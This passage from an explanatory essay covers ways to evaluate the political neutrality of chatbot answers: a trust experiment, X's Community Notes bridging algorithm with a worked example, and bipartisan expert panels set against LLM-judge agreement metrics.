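| Wrongly called a false headline true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

People lowered their trust in false headlines about as much whether the chatbot's politics seemed close to their own or far from them. Its perceived politics mattered only for true headlines that suited the other party. In the first experiment, people's trust in these headlines rose less if they saw the chatbot as politically distant and more if they saw it as moderate.

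People who would choose different sources will often accept a verdict based on the other side's sources. This is partly because the two chatbots were similar despite their different lists of outlets. The researchers told both to consult fact-checking sites such as Snopes where possible, and both labeled at least 80% of headlines correctly. If the chatbots had regularly given opposite verdicts, one side or the other might have stopped trusting them.

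When the chatbot wrongly rated a true headline "false", trust in the headline fell about as much as it rose when the chatbot correctly rated it "true". Many people followed the chatbot when it was wrong, even though they had citations and could ask unlimited questions. Acceptance by both sides is therefore poor evidence that an answer is reliable.

### Community Notes

The social network X has a system called Community Notes, which lets users write a note that adds context to a post. Other users rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and X shows it to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

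X doesn't ask raters for their party. Its software infers their viewpoints from how they have rated other notes, using a formula that Stefan Wojcik and colleagues set out in *Birdwatch* (2022), named after the system's original title:

Predicted rating = baseline + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. The software looks for the values that best predict all the ratings. It multiplies the rater's viewpoint by the note's and adds the result to the predicted rating, so matching signs raise the prediction and opposite signs lower it. The note's helpfulness score is what remains after the software has accounted for these viewpoints. In the basic version, a note needs a score of at least 0.40 to appear.

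An invented example shows how this differs from a vote. Suppose 90 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 10 have a viewpoint of −1, the baseline is 0.2, and all raters are equally lenient.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Group of 90 who rate it helpful | 100% | 80% |
| Group of 10 who rate it helpful | 0% | 80% |
| All raters who rate it helpful | 90% | 80% |
| Note's viewpoint | 0.5 | 0 |
| Note's helpfulness score | 0.3 | 0.6 |
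| Does it appear? | No | Yes |

Note A would win a vote. But the formula attributes much of its support to viewpoint, since 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 gives the larger group's rating of 1 and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 gives the smaller group's rating of 0. Note B has less support overall but gets it equally from both groups. (The real software also penalizes large values, especially for helpfulness, so that it explains ratings by viewpoint where it can.)

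The system has to work despite strong partisanship among its users. In *Birds of a Feather Don't Fact-Check Each Other* (2022), Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand found that users were more likely to write negative notes about posts from political opponents and to rate opponents' notes as unhelpful. Even so, Matthew Allen and colleagues (2024) reported in *JAMA* that 97.5% of a sample of 205 published notes on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate.

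The main drawback is that few notes are published. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found in 2025 that more than 90% of 1.76 million notes had never reached the public. Many probably deserved to fail or attracted too few ratings. But an accurate note will also fail if one side dislikes its content, which is most likely on the topics where opponents most need a shared source. A missing note doesn't mean a post is accurate.

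The basic formula also gives each rater only one viewpoint number, which works best if the same people oppose each other on every issue. The PARETO data suggest that people who oppose each other on one issue often agree on another. Most participants took a mixture of liberal and conservative positions on their four issues, and opinions on labor unions and the death penalty had little to do with the main left-right divide. A note on the death penalty could therefore win support from both left and right even if nearly everyone who approved of it was on the same side of that issue.

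Applying the formula to chatbots would be harder still, because usually only one person sees each answer, while thousands may see the same post. An evaluator would need a fixed set of answers and raters who each graded many of them. The evaluator could then run the formula separately for each standard, such as whether the citations support the claims, and publish which standards raters who usually disagree can agree on. That would be more informative than a single rating of "helpful", which could reflect tone, accuracy or politics.

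People on X can also now ask a chatbot and get an answer without waiting for opponents to agree on one. He and colleagues cite preliminary research linking the launch of the Grok and Perplexity chatbots on the platform to lower use of Community Notes.

### Bipartisan expert panels

An evaluator can recruit experts from both parties instead of surveying the public. Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* argues that ordinary raters can judge whether an answer is coherent but usually lack the background for harder questions, such as whether an answer on Iranian nuclear negotiations gives the best version of each argument. Forum AI prefers former policymakers, investigative journalists and academics because each may catch errors the others miss. It also names its experts, reasoning that people with public reputations are harder to pressure.

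The argument about expertise is convincing for provenance and omissions, because a rater can't judge either without knowing the subject. The argument about reputation is weaker. A former official's reputation may depend on one party's approval, which would give the official a reason to grade as that party would like.

Forum AI wants both parties represented, but not as an end in itself, and it warns that insisting on equal numbers can make it harder to find independent thinkers. That is reasonable if the goal is to get the best judgment, but an evaluator who wants to show that opponents accept the standards needs enough people from each side to compare their marks.

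The usual figure for the quality of an LLM judge, such as the 86% match with the expert consensus in NewsBench, doesn't make that comparison. Suppose a panel of three Democrats and three Republicans grades two answers from 1 to 5, and the evaluator takes the average as the consensus:

| | Democrats' marks | Republicans' marks | Consensus | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 |
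| Second answer | 5, 5, 5 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 3 |

The judge matches the consensus both times. But on the second answer, the parties disagree completely, and nobody on the panel gave the mark that the judge has learned to give. A high match rate shows that a model can predict the panel's combined mark, whether or not the experts agreed. If the experts settle their differences in discussion before the evaluator records a mark, the disagreement won't appear in the data.

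The evaluator would measure agreement between parties by having the experts grade separately, then comparing their grades in pairs. If two Democrats or two Republicans give the same mark 85% of the time, but a Democrat and a Republican do so only 65% of the time, politics is probably affecting the grades. If all three kinds of pair agree about 85% of the time, the experts are applying the standard in the same way. Forum AI does not seem to have published such figures.

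These percentages also need to be compared with the agreement expected by chance. If every expert passes 80% of answers, two experts who passed answers at random would still agree 68% of the time, because they would both pass an answer 64% of the time and both fail it 4% of the time. An agreement rate of 70% would then be almost no evidence that the experts share standards.

Party labels may not be the right way to divide a panel, either. Three Democrats and three Republicans could all support free trade, and their agreement about an answer on tariffs would then be little evidence that protectionists accept the standard. Stray and colleagues avoided this problem by asking participants for their positions on each issue, and an evaluator could do the same with experts.

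Even a politically balanced panel may not represent the public. Forum AI looks for experts who can set aside their own views and present opposing arguments fairly, and such experts are more likely to agree with each other than typical supporters of their parties are. Their agreement would be good evidence that skilled people with different politics can apply a standard the same way. To find out whether voters accept the grades, the evaluator would have to survey voters on both sides and show them the graded answers, including some with grades that go against their own side.
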